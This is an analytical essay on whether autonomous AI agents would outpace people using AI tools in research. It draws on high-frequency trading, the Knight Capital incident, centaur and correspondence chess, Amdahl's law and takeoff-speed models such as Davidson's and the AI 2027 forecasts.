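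Suppose instead that checking takes longer when there is more to check. If a person needs one minute to check each hour of human thinking that the AI has replaced, the checking takes 33 hours, whether it happens in 20 sessions or in 2,000. The project then takes 73 hours, nearly twice the 40 hours the agent needs. At six minutes per hour, the checking takes 200 hours and the project takes 240, six times as long as the agent needs. Larger batches spare the person some interruptions, but they do not reduce the amount of checking.

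Reading everything a fast model writes would take too long. In 40 hours, a model that writes 75 words a second produces 10.8 million words. A person who reads 240 words a minute would need 750 hours to read them, longer than the whole project with 2,000 hand-offs. The person could read a summary one hundredth as long in seven and a half hours, but would have to trust that it had kept the parts that mattered.

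Large batches work best when results are much easier to check than to find. A chemist can test whether a new catalyst works without reading how the AI came up with it. Large batches work badly when the value of a result lies in the reasoning, or when a person has to decide which of several half-finished ideas deserves another month of work.

In one theoretical physics project, AI did all the writing and calculating while a physicist decided where the work should go. *The final few feet* (Duraisamy, 2026) discusses how Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, guided Claude 4.5 through a research problem from start to finish without touching a file himself. He also used GPT-5.2 to cross-check the work and get some of the results. The resulting paper contains a new factorisation theorem, a type of result that lets physicists split a complicated calculation into simpler parts.

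Duraisamy thinks people pay too little attention to this interaction between scientist and model, and argues that it is what really matters, "right now at least". If so, the hand-offs in Schwartz's project were part of the research, and an agent that skipped them would have finished sooner with a worse paper or none. That is good evidence about the models of early 2026 but weaker evidence about later ones, because Schwartz's guidance was valuable only where his judgement was better than the model's. As models improve, this will be true less often, but a scientist who still wants to approve each step will take as long to do so as before.

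## Trading and chess, where delay can be measured

The hand-off times in the examples so far, 15 minutes and two hours, were assumptions. In financial markets and chess, people have measured real delays, and both activities have a fast and a slow form. Trading programs place orders within microseconds, but their strategies may take months to design. A chess game can last minutes, or years if played by correspondence. If agents have a big advantage only in quick interaction, as in Grace's sketch, people with tools should do badly in the fast forms and well in the slow ones.

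### Orders that no person could approve

In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial transactions. Markets are now almost entirely electronic, and *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured how fast they have become. When the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index moves in Chicago, many related prices around the world are immediately out of date, and everyone watching knows which way to trade. Fast firms race to accept the outdated offers, while the firms that made those offers race to cancel them. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so even a tiny lead decides who wins.

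Ordinary market records leave out the losing messages in these races, which arrive too late to change anything. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all the messages for the shares of Britain's 350 largest listed companies over nine weeks in 2015. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest, had 537 races a day, and races made up about 22% of the index's trading volume.

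A person needs about a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, which is at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin. Approving an order takes longer. At two seconds per race, a person would need about thirty hours to get through one day's races in the FTSE 100.

The average race is worth only about £2, so it is the kind of brief, unimportant task in which Grace would expect an agent to do well. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races add up to about $5 billion a year in the world's share markets, so a decisive advantage in very small tasks can be worth a lot of money.

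Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives more recent figures for Eurex, its futures and options exchange. The exchange's own equipment prevented any firm from reacting to market news in less than 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). In the most active products, about ten firms reacted within 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own machines added less than 43 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about 13 metres. The fastest firms start sending an order before they have received the whole message that prompts it. If the full message turns out not to matter, they redirect the half-sent order to an address where the exchange discards it.

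High-frequency trading, which depends on such speeds, accounts for just over half of share trading in the US and between 24% and 43% in Europe, according to WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*. Algorithmic trading is a wider category that also includes programs that split a pension fund's large order into small pieces. Estimates from around 2022, quoted in The TRADE's *Beyond the Data*, put it at 60–73% of US share trading, 40–50% of European share trading and more than 70% of futures trading.

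Microseconds matter this much partly because of the exchanges' rules. An exchange could instead collect orders for a short time and process them together, so that a tiny lead would give no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races in this way would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. People would probably still be too slow to approve each order, but firms would have less reason to spend money to be slightly faster than their rivals.

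### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

People who cannot approve each order can still watch a trading program and stop it if something goes wrong. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, relied on this kind of supervision on 1 August 2012. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later reconstructed what happened.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of the morning's orders triggered it. The program should have stopped trading once it had filled each order, but Knight had since moved the code that tracked how much it had filled, so it kept trading.

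In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's main monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts, so it depended entirely on a person noticing the problem. It also did not show the limits for each account, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from, and the server kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. The account involved had a limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it. At that morning's average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed that limit in about a second.

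Staff also had a chance to prevent the loss before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Until the market opened, people had enough time to act, but after that only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small. People can take weeks to decide how much a program may risk, as long as it does not have to wait for them while it trades.

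Knight's faulty program followed fixed rules, so it was not an AI agent in any interesting sense. An AI agent might have recognised the error, but if it had made an error of its own, the people watching would not have found it any faster.

### Who designs the strategies

Deciding how to trade is much slower work. A team looks for a pattern in prices, writes a program to exploit it, tests it on past data and then risks some money. Firms in the microsecond races buy microwave links, special hardware and space on the roofs of exchanges, but Aquilina and colleagues suggest that skilled people may be the most important thing these firms pay for.

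Trading firms have little reason to publish how they find strategies, so outsiders cannot say confidently how much of this work AI had taken over by 2026. The share of trading that is automated does not measure this, because a program may place every order in a strategy that people spent months designing.

Even a very fast designer would sometimes have to wait for evidence. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, describing quantitative investing as being right 50.75% of the time. Distinguishing that record from coin-tossing by two standard errors, a common threshold, takes about 18,000 independent trades. A firm that races in every FTSE 100 share could make that many in a day. A strategy that makes one independent trade a month in each of 100 shares would need 15 years.

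Designers can test a slow strategy on old prices instead, but these tests become less reliable as they try more strategies. If an agent tests 1,000 worthless strategies on the same price history, about 23 will pass by luck. A faster-thinking agent produces more strategies but has no more price history to test them on.

If a strategy needs months of live trading to test, a person who takes a day to review it will be only slightly slower than an agent. The agent's advantage would be much larger if historical prices were enough to test the strategy, because it could run hundreds of tests overnight, using each result to design the next test. Finding a strategy early is valuable, as it was for Gwern's hedge fund, because a strategy usually earns less once rivals have found it.

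### Chess in an hour

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which each had a PC with chess software. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that they were playing against the clock and had little time to consult it. The computers still cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, and the match ended 3–3, whereas he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier.

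In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. In the final, each side had an hour plus 15 seconds a move, an average of about 105 seconds a move over 40 moves. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports the surprise win of two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers. Some grandmasters in the event were rated 1,000 points higher than they were. Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent would expect to score about one point in 300 games.

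The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked no more than three candidate moves, divided the analysis between them, and compared the results from different chess programs. They knew each program's tendencies and sometimes overruled its choice. In the decisive game, almost every program recommended a quiet pawn move at one point, but they moved their queen instead, to make their opponent misplace his queen. They also said the short time limit was a weakness, because they could not always work through very complicated positions before they had to move.

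Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players who used their computers less well. His conclusion relies heavily on a final with one win and three draws, but the amateurs had also come through the qualifying stage. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) also describes human–computer teams as outperforming the best machines in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008.

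Computers playing without human help were close behind. In the sixth tournament of the series, a 32-processor computer playing alone came first in a qualifying stage with 112 participants (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It finished only sixth in the final, which the programmer Vasik Rajlich won with the help of his wife Iweta, a chess master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Ten years later, an engine playing alone won a large freestyle tournament, and the best human–computer team came third.

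### Chess at five days a move

Players in the world correspondence championship have 50 days for every ten moves and may use engines. They have about 4,000 times as long per move as the amateurs had in 2005, so the time it takes to consult an engine hardly matters. If slowness were people's only weakness, they should still be useful here.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), winner of the 32nd world championship, describes several of his own games. In one, a respected opening book recommended castling, and the engines of the time agreed because the line that followed won a pawn. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a draw despite the extra pawn, so he chose a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. The difference between the two endgames lay too far ahead for the engines to find. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion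 with a new move that seemed to lose a piece until its point became clear several moves later.

Edwards writes that engines based on neural networks have changed everything. In the world final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves until his opponent advanced a particular pawn to the square Edwards wanted. The next part of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and chess rules let a player claim a draw after 50 such moves. He had to try something else, and the game ended in a draw. He thinks such very slow plans may be the main hope left for people.

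| World final | Dates | Games finished | Draws | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd | June 2020 to October 2022 | 136 | 119 | 17 |
| 33rd | November 2022 to August 2025 | 136 | 126 | 10 |
| 34th | December 2024, still in progress in August 2026 | about 57 of 105 | about 57 | 0 |

Even the few wins had little to do with chess. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a forum post. Edwards took the title with two wins, one of them due to a clerical error. In the next final, all ten wins followed the sudden death of one player (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*), and ten players shared the championship. The 34th final had produced only draws by the time of the following year's report (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). About 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments end in draws,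 according to Nickel (2025), *Not all draws are the same*, which introduces a trial of a scoring system that can give one player more points than the other for a draw.

Draws alone do not show that the people now contribute nothing. Perfect play from the normal starting position probably leads to a draw, so once engines make hardly any mistakes, even a brilliant partner has almost no room to improve the result. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes the claim that AI helps a person from the claim that the team beats the AI alone. Testing the second claim requires results for the AI alone, which the correspondence finals do not provide because every finalist is a person who can use an engine.

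To reduce draws, engine championships start games from lopsided openings, which each pair of engines plays twice with colours reversed, and some of those games produce winners. A match from such openings between an engine alone and a person who has the same engine and several days per move would better test what the person adds.

*Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* suggests, with low confidence, that people may still contribute by telling the engine which lines to analyse, since there are far too many for any computer to examine them all. If so, their role has moved from choosing moves to directing the search, much as Schwartz directed the physics without doing the calculations.

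### A slow partner or a worse one

A commenter on Grace's essay objected to its claim about tools, arguing that people are likely to make a human-machine combination worse. The commenter cited chess, where two decades after computers first beat the best human, adding a person to a program no longer gave any advantage. According to *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), Gwern had gone further and saw no chance of any human-machine partnership staying useful for more than ten years. Chess partnerships seem to have lasted longer, since Edwards beat the Russian champion in the slowest form of the game twenty years after Deep Blue's victory.

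A person who can overrule a chess engine will make its play worse if they do so when the engine is right. Always accepting the engine's move adds nothing, so to help, the person has to know when to overrule it. If a person finds the best move 60% of the time and an engine 70%, independently of each other, then when only one of them is right, it is the person 39% of the time. Someone who knows what kinds of position the engine misjudges therefore has plenty of chances to help. If the engine improves to 99%, this share falls to 1.5%, and even a good judge of the engine's weaknesses would usually be wrong to overrule it.

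Shoresh's experiments suggest that a weaker player can still be useful to a stronger one. He simulated teams by pairing Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, with a program that imitates human play. He found that the pair had high potential to outperform either program alone if the better of their moves could be chosen reliably. But a network he trained to choose between the moves, without any chess expertise, chose better than an expert. So even if human-like ideas remain useful in chess, a person may not be needed to supply them or to decide when to use them.

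An agent can therefore outdo a person with tools either because the person is too slow or because the person's judgement is worse than the tool's. More time helps only if the problem is slowness. A trader with a few minutes per order might approve orders sensibly, but the opportunity is gone in microseconds. A correspondence chess player already has five days a move, and another five would hardly help. Only the trader's problem depends on quick interaction, so people can lose their usefulness in slow work as well. Grace's calculator has no bearing on this, because a calculator does not have better judgement about mortgages than its owner.

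Someone whose judgement is worse than a tool's can get equally good results by following its advice. A correspondence chess player who always plays the engine's first choice may be redundant, but will not do much worse than the engine. A slow person who accepts all the advice is still delayed by having to read and approve each step. So where tools are as good as agents, people's worse judgement gives agents a decisive advantage only if people insist on overruling their tools, but people's slowness does so wherever delay does enough harm.

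Correspondence chess does not penalise slow play within the time limit. The 33rd championship final took nearly two years and nine months. At the pace of the 2005 tournament, engines could have played a 40-move game in under two and a half hours, and all 136 games at once with enough computers, but finishing early would have earned no points. Research often does reward finishing first, so speed can be an advantage in a five-year programme even if the work never requires a quick reaction.

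Chess engines also had an unusually good way to develop judgement. The rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and every game has a definite result, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from them. Fast trading has some of the same advantages, since a firm learns within seconds whether a trade has made money. A scientist who chooses between two half-formed theories may not learn for years whether the choice was right, and an AI that has to learn from the outcome must wait as long. The history of chess is therefore a poor basis for predicting when AI's scientific judgement will overtake people's. One reader of avturchin's post also doubted that partnerships in games like chess are a good guide to partnerships elsewhere.

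## How much of a research project AI must do before the whole speeds up

A chess engine can play a whole game without help, but research involves many activities, such as reading, planning, coding, running experiments and writing. AI will probably be able to do some of them years before others. Until it can do them all, the parts left to people will limit the pace of the whole project.

### Amdahl's law

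In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest of the program soon takes up most of the time. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose that a team would need 1,000 days for a project without AI. AI takes over work that used to fill a share *p* of that time, and does it *s* times as fast. The remaining work still takes (1 − *p*) × 1,000 days, and AI's part takes *p* × 1,000 / *s* days. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole project:

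*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law. If AI does its part thirty times as fast as people did, the results are as follows.

| Share of the original time that AI takes over | People's part | AI's part | Whole project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 days | 17 days | 517 days | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 100 days | 30 days | 130 days | 7.7 times |
| 99% | 10 days | 33 days | 43 days | 23 times |
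| 100% | 0 days | 33 days | 33 days | 30 times |

Most of the speed-up comes when AI takes over the last few per cent of the work. If AI does 90% of a 1,000-day project, the 100 days of work left to people make up 77% of the time the project still takes, and cutting them to ten days would triple its speed. A faster AI would help much less, because even an infinitely fast one would leave those 100 days, limiting the total speed-up to ten times. In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

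If we count the days saved instead, automating the first half of the work matters more than automating the last tenth, because it saves 483 days rather than 97. A laboratory with one urgent project might be happy with the 130 days it would take if AI did 90% of the work. But a laboratory that does such projects one after another would finish 28 in ten years at that level, and 85 if AI did 99%.

An agent that can do a whole 1,000-day project takes 33 days. For a person with equally fast tools to take at most 10% longer, they could do only about three and a half days of the original work themselves.

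The formula leaves out hand-offs, which would slow the person down further. Counting tasks rather than time also makes it easy to overestimate *p*. If an AI can do 99 tasks out of 100, but the remaining task used to take as long as all the others together, the AI has taken over only half the work.

### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Jacky Liang argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that people will keep a share of the work in any project that contains something new. Liang treats a task as a sequence of *E* small decisions. A fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) of them are novel, which means that the AI cannot tell from what it already knows what the person would want. People have to specify what they want in those cases. They also have to check the AI's output, correct its mistakes and divide the work into pieces it can handle. If each of these activities costs a fixed amount of effort per decision,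 on average, the total human effort is

*H* = (ν + *c*<sub>check</sub> + *c*<sub>correct</sub> + *c*<sub>divide</sub>) × *E*

A better AI makes the four numbers in the brackets smaller, but as long as any of them is above zero, a task twice as large needs twice as much human effort. Human effort stops growing with the size of the task only when all four reach zero. The model has no stage in between, which Liang calls its sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong. This prediction depends on five assumptions.

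| Liang's assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One general instruction can settle many smaller decisions, so people have less to specify |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and a constant share are novel | If the AI can guess some novel decisions correctly, people do less, but their effort still grows in proportion to the task |
| Checking takes effort in proportion to the output | With automatic tests or computer-checked proofs, people need hardly more effort to check a large task than a small one |
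| People know what they want and tell the AI | If people discover what they want along the way, they have to stay involved; if the AI pursues goals of its own, it needs no instructions |
| The AI does not learn during the task | Fewer decisions are novel as the work goes on, so human effort grows much more slowly than the task |

Liang thinks that if the model fails, the most likely reason is learning during a task. If the chance that a decision is novel were one half for the second decision, one third for the third, and so on, a task of 1,000 decisions would contain about seven novel ones, and a task of a million only about 14.

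Liang thinks automatic checking helps less, because finding out that an answer is wrong does not reveal the right one. In one version of the model, with 30% of decisions novel, perfect automatic checking reduces human effort per decision from 0.37 to 0.08, where 1 is the effort of specifying one novel decision. This is a large saving, but human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task.

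Liang also ran simulations. When 30% of decisions were novel, people spent 0.84 units of effort per decision with a weaker AI and 0.36 with a stronger one that corrected most of its own mistakes. In both cases, human effort grew in proportion to the size of the task. But the program decided at random whether each decision was novel and whether the AI got it right, using probabilities Liang had chosen, and then added fixed amounts of effort, so anyone can work out the 0.84 by hand. As Liang says, the simulations "do not 'prove' the model". They illustrate its assumptions and are not evidence about real research.

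Even if the assumptions hold, people may not slow a project down much. The limit in Amdahl's law depends on the size of people's share of the work, which can be constant and still tiny. In one of Liang's own calculations, for example, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To keep the chance of a mistake between checks to about 20%, a person has to check once every 22 steps. That becomes once every four steps at 95% reliability and once every 223 at 99.9%.

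Suppose the 2,000-hour project from earlier has one step for each hour of human thinking. It would need 500 checks at 95% reliability, about 90 at 99%, and nine at 99.9%. If each check takes 15 minutes, checking would take 125 hours at 95% reliability and a little over two hours at 99.9%. A project twice as long would need twice as many checks at each level of reliability, but at 99.9% a person with tools would be only about 6% slower than an agent that needs 40 hours.

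Liang applies the model to a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% consists of new insights, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to about tenfold, which fits the forecast. But the 90% is assumed rather than measured, and the limit holds only if AI does not speed up the new insights.

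An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a researcher could work through a year's worth of successive insights in a few days, but extra copies would not speed this up. The novelty bottleneck is therefore mainly a problem for people using tools and for companies that hope to replace fast thinking with many copies. It is not much of an obstacle to a fast agent that can come up with the new ideas itself. Whether AI can do that is a separate question, and Liang's model does not cover AI that acts on its own goals.

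### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The forecasts behind the *AI 2027* scenario include some very large speed-ups in AI research. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay published the same month, lists their central estimates of how much AI would speed up this research at each of four milestones. By Amdahl's law, each speed-up limits the share of the original work that could still take as long as before.

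| Milestone | Speed-up of AI research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Most that could remain at the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 3.4 years | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | 0.05% |

If AI research moved from each milestone to the next at the listed speed, about 117 years of human research would take less than two years. To reach the 2,000-fold speed-up, the work that AI doesn't speed up could take at most one hour of a working year.

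The essay's author doubts that so little would be left over. Besides designing and running experiments, AI companies have to collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and evaluate safety, and some of this will be harder to automate than the rest. One commenter on the essay imagined 200 activities, each taking up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is much better than people at 190 of them but little help with the other ten, those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast.

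Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the milestones already rule this out. An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it can match the best people at whatever task would otherwise hold up the research, and work about thirty times as fast. So even if it were no better than people at the ten difficult activities, it would do them in a thirtieth of the time, and the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. Another reply compared this with copying the 1,000 best mathematicians and running the copies at 1,000 times human speed. The copies could do all the work the originals did, so no part of it would stay at the old speed.

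The essay's author agreed that the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones, and decided that the real disagreement was about how long AI would take to reach them. That is a better question to argue about, because requiring a superhuman AI researcher to have no serious weakness in any part of the work makes the speed-up easier to believe but the milestone harder to reach. Until AI reaches it, Amdahl's law still limits the speed-up. An AI that writes excellent code but chooses experiments badly has to wait for people to choose them.

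The *AI 2027* forecasters had also anticipated the objection and answered it with an example. Suppose researchers spend half their time implementing experiments and AI does not speed this up. By Amdahl's law, research could go at most twice as fast. But if AI chose much better experiments, each might teach researchers three times as much, and progress could more than double even if implementation got no faster. The essay's author replied that AI research has so many different parts that strength in one cannot always make up for weakness in another.

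### Complements and substitutes

The forecasters' example shows that the simple formula's main weakness is assuming a fixed list of tasks. In practice, a laboratory would shift its work towards what AI does well. If analysing data became almost free, researchers could get more out of old data before paying for new experiments. Economists call two tasks substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other.

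Suppose a scientist spends half of each week planning experiments and half analysing the results. If AI takes over the analysis, the scientist can plan experiments all week and so plans twice as many. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of analysis and more would be useless, the laboratory produces twice as many results. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when AI takes over half the work. But if further analysis reveals more about each experiment, the laboratory can more than double its output.

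A common formula for this is *R* = (½*a*<sup>θ</sup> + ½*b*<sup>θ</sup>)<sup>1/θ</sup>. *R* is research output, and *a* and *b* are the amounts of analysis and planning, relative to their amounts before AI. θ (theta) represents how easily one task can replace the other. In the example, *b* is 2.

| How the tasks are related | θ | Output with 30 times as much analysis | Output with unlimited analysis |
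|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements | −∞ | 2 times | 2 times |
| Strong complements | −1 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| Weaker complements | −0.5 | 5.1 times | 8 times |
| Borderline | 0 | 7.7 times | No limit |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 16 times | No limit |

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) provides evidence on where real research falls in this table. It draws on an earlier study, which Jones co-wrote, that looked at hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found complements in all of them, with θ at about −1 in the typical field. The study compared teams of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

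Jones also gives an example from economics. His computer takes a minute to do the matrix calculation for one large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not improved by anything like that factor. This is a good reason to doubt that a huge improvement in one narrow task can make up for slowness in the others. It is weaker evidence about an AI that improves many tasks at once.

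Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model larger gains from improving a single task. They multiply a team's productivity at choosing questions, having ideas, designing solutions and testing them, so a tenfold improvement in design alone makes the whole process ten times as productive. However, they assume that at least some of these stages will still require human judgement over the next ten years or so.

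When the steps of a project are complements, automating some of them can also raise the value of the work that people keep. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) describes a model in which the quality of the whole depends on the product of the qualities of its parts. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a project has ten steps, a person gets each one right 95% of the time, and a mistake in any step ruins the result. The project succeeds about 60% of the time. If AI does five of the steps perfectly, this rises to 77%. If the person also uses the time saved to get the other five right 99% of the time, it rises to 95%. People with AI tools would do well in such work, provided they are better than AI at the steps they keep.

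### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used a formula of this kind to forecast how fast AI would improve as it took over more work. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He tracks the share of the economy's cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020, and mainly tries to estimate how long AI would take to get from 20% to 100%.

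Davidson's best guess is that training an AI to do all the tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) as training one to do 20% of them. He considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He then simulates how long companies would take to go from 20% to 100% as they spent more money and AI took over more of the research. The median simulation takes about three years. A tenth of the simulations take less than ten months, and another tenth take more than twelve years.

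In this model, automation raises research output in two ways. If AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − *x*), the limit in Amdahl's law. A company can also run far more AI workers on the automated tasks than it had people, which partly makes up for the shortage of people on the remaining tasks. With Davidson's best guess for θ, −0.5, the two effects together can multiply output by up to 1/(1 − *x*)³.

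| Share of research tasks automated | Minimum effect on research output | Maximum effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

These are immediate effects, which shrink later as the easier discoveries run out. Davidson's own guesses are near the minimum. In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimates that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make it about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% would make it about 1.8 times as fast.

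He also points out that it is hard to automate just 20% of a job, because the tasks depend on each other in messy ways and companies have arranged them for one person who knows the whole context. Reorganising work around a new technology usually takes decades. If the share of a job that AI can do rose from 20% to 100% in three years, many employers would not have time to reorganise, and might go from using little AI to using it for everything. The period when people with AI tools do best could then be short.

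Later models give very different results, mainly because they treat bottlenecks differently. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) included the rest of the economy in their model, where higher output pays for more research and more computers. In a column about this work, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they report that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, meaning growth that accelerates without limit.

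The 13% figure assumes that θ is zero, so tasks that only people can do never become a firm limit. Davidson and colleagues explain that with stronger complements, growth would tail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. Agrawal and colleagues cite another model of the economy, with strong complements, in which automation raises output by only 4% after 20 years. Since Jones's evidence suggests that research tasks are strong complements, the 13% is a poor guide to how much of a research project AI must do.

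Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, covers only AI research and accounts for bottlenecks. With his value of θ, research output can reach at most about six times what people alone would produce if people still do half the tasks, and about 370 times if they do a tenth.

A company gets near these limits only if it has plenty of AI labour. With a fixed number of chips, automating more tasks leaves fewer AI workers for each one. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress therefore keeps accelerating only if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles both the limit that human tasks impose and the AI labour the chips can supply. His central estimates are 3.45 doublings of the limit and 1.07 of AI labour per doubling of research, so a lack of AI labour is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations.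 The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

### How large a share is enough

The thresholds in these models differ partly because they are for different outcomes.

| Model | Outcome | What AI must do | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law | Tenfold speed-up | 93% of the original work, if AI is thirty times as fast; more than 90% at any speed | The list of work is fixed; hand-offs take no time |
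| Jones | Tenfold speed-up | About half of the tasks people do now, if AI is almost infinitely productive; 80%, if machines become about ten times as productive | θ is −1; machines already do half of all research tasks; laboratories move money to where it helps most |
| Davidson | Tenfold research output | Between 54% and 90% of tasks, depending on how much AI labour there is | θ is −0.5; experiments and equipment do not hold research up |
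| Davidson and colleagues | Explosive economic growth | 13% of tasks in every sector | θ is zero; higher output pays for more AI and research |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | AI progress that keeps accelerating | No fixed share; the part left to people must shrink fast enough | Chips and staff are fixed; experiments do not hold research up |
| *The Novelty Bottleneck* | Human effort that no longer grows with the task | Everything, including checking and correction | The five assumptions listed earlier |

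In the models that include bottlenecks, AI would have to do at least half of the work, and perhaps more than nine-tenths, for research to go ten times as fast. Where the figure falls in that range depends largely on how well AI's strengths can make up for what it cannot do. Growiec (2021) similarly concludes in *Automation, Partial and Full* that the shortage of essential human work limits the growth of whole economies until AI can do complex tasks from beginning to end.

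Nobody yet knows which research tasks will stay difficult for AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues found no data on this, or on how much those tasks would slow AI research. They judged that automation had not yet raised productivity enough for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, but that the newest systems were probably getting close.

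When people use AI as a tool, the time they spend checking its work sets a further limit that these thresholds do not include. Jones, Davidson and Tadepalli all assume that an automated task no longer takes up a person's time. If people spend six minutes checking for each hour of human work that AI replaces, as in the earlier example, a project could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did all of it.

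## An imagined AI laboratory with researchers thirty times faster

Several thought experiments remove human checking by imagining an AI company with no human researchers. Its AI workers never wait for a person, so any remaining delay must have another cause. The most likely cause is a shortage of experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas rather than to run the AI workers.

AI researchers often cannot tell whether a change to a model will improve it until they train a model with the change and measure the result. A researcher who thinks thirty times as fast can plan the test and read the result sooner, but the chips take as long as before to train the model.

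### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee of their company. Each copy had the employee's skills and thought 30 times as fast, which gave the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. Running the copies cost nothing, and the compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate.

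Each researcher chose a project they had worked on that had lasted at least a month, and estimated how long it would have taken in the imagined company. They then made the same estimate for several years of overall AI progress.

| Researcher | Past project | AI progress as a whole | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 3 years' progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 times, rising to 3 |
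| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly much more | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in under 4 months; 10 in 3 or 4 years | 10 times, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1 year; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 times, rising to 5–10 |

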